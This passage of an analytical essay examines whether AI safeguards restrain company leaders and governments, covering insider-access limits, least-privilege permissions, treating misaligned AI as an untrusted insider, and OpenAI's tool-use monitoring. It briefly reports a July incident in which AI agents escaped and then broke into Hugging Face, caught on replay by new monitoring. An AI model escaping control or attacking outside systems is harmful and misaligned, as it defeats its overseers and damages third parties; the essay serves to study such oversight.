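| Anthropic's limits on military use | No | No | Partly, until the government changes supplier | Anthropic, under pressure |
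| China's AI rules | Yes | Yes | No | The Chinese government |

The laws are the only safeguards that a company leader clearly could not override alone. Zhang and colleagues note that overriding the American state laws would generally take an act of Congress, despite a December 2025 executive order against such laws. Almost none of the safeguards in the table guard against governments, except for limits that companies set.

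### Safeguards against theft also restrain insiders

Defenders of the current safeguards can reply that the table is too harsh, because many measures against thieves and accidents also hinder a company's own leaders. OpenAI designs its security against "external and internal adversaries". Employees should have access only to what their job requires, several people should approve changes to critical systems, and the company should log and review who uses what. An engineer who wanted to plant a secret loyalty in a model would have to get it past colleagues. A chief executive would too, and would probably also need an engineer to write the code.

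Shah and colleagues also want fewer people to be able to access a model's weights on their own. To defend against a misaligned AI system, they treat it as an untrusted insider, restricting its access and monitoring it constantly. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) plan for AI that malfunctions or pursues the wrong goals, and recommend giving each system only the permissions its task requires. If a system can't send orders to military drones, a defence minister can't use it to turn them against parliament without first changing its permissions.

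Companies have also tightened these measures since the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before it is released to the public. OpenAI now monitors every internal use in which a model can operate tools. When the company replayed the records of the July attack, the new system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today. Someone who deliberately used the company's agents to attack others would leave the same kind of records.

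This reply is strong for most insiders and fairly good for an opportunistic chief executive, who would need more accomplices and leave more evidence than before. Anthropic plans similar measures, including central records of its AI development that AI would search for suspicious behaviour by people as well as models.

The protection is weaker against the insiders with the most access. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its most capable models at the time, so that it no longer required protection against "sophisticated insiders", meaning people with access to the systems that handle model weights. At OpenAI, the results of security assessments go to the leadership. Logs can deter a dishonest engineer, but a chief executive may be able to decide who reads them. OpenAI's new evaluators are to examine the monitoring systems, which could change this, but only if the company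 lets them see how its leaders use the models.
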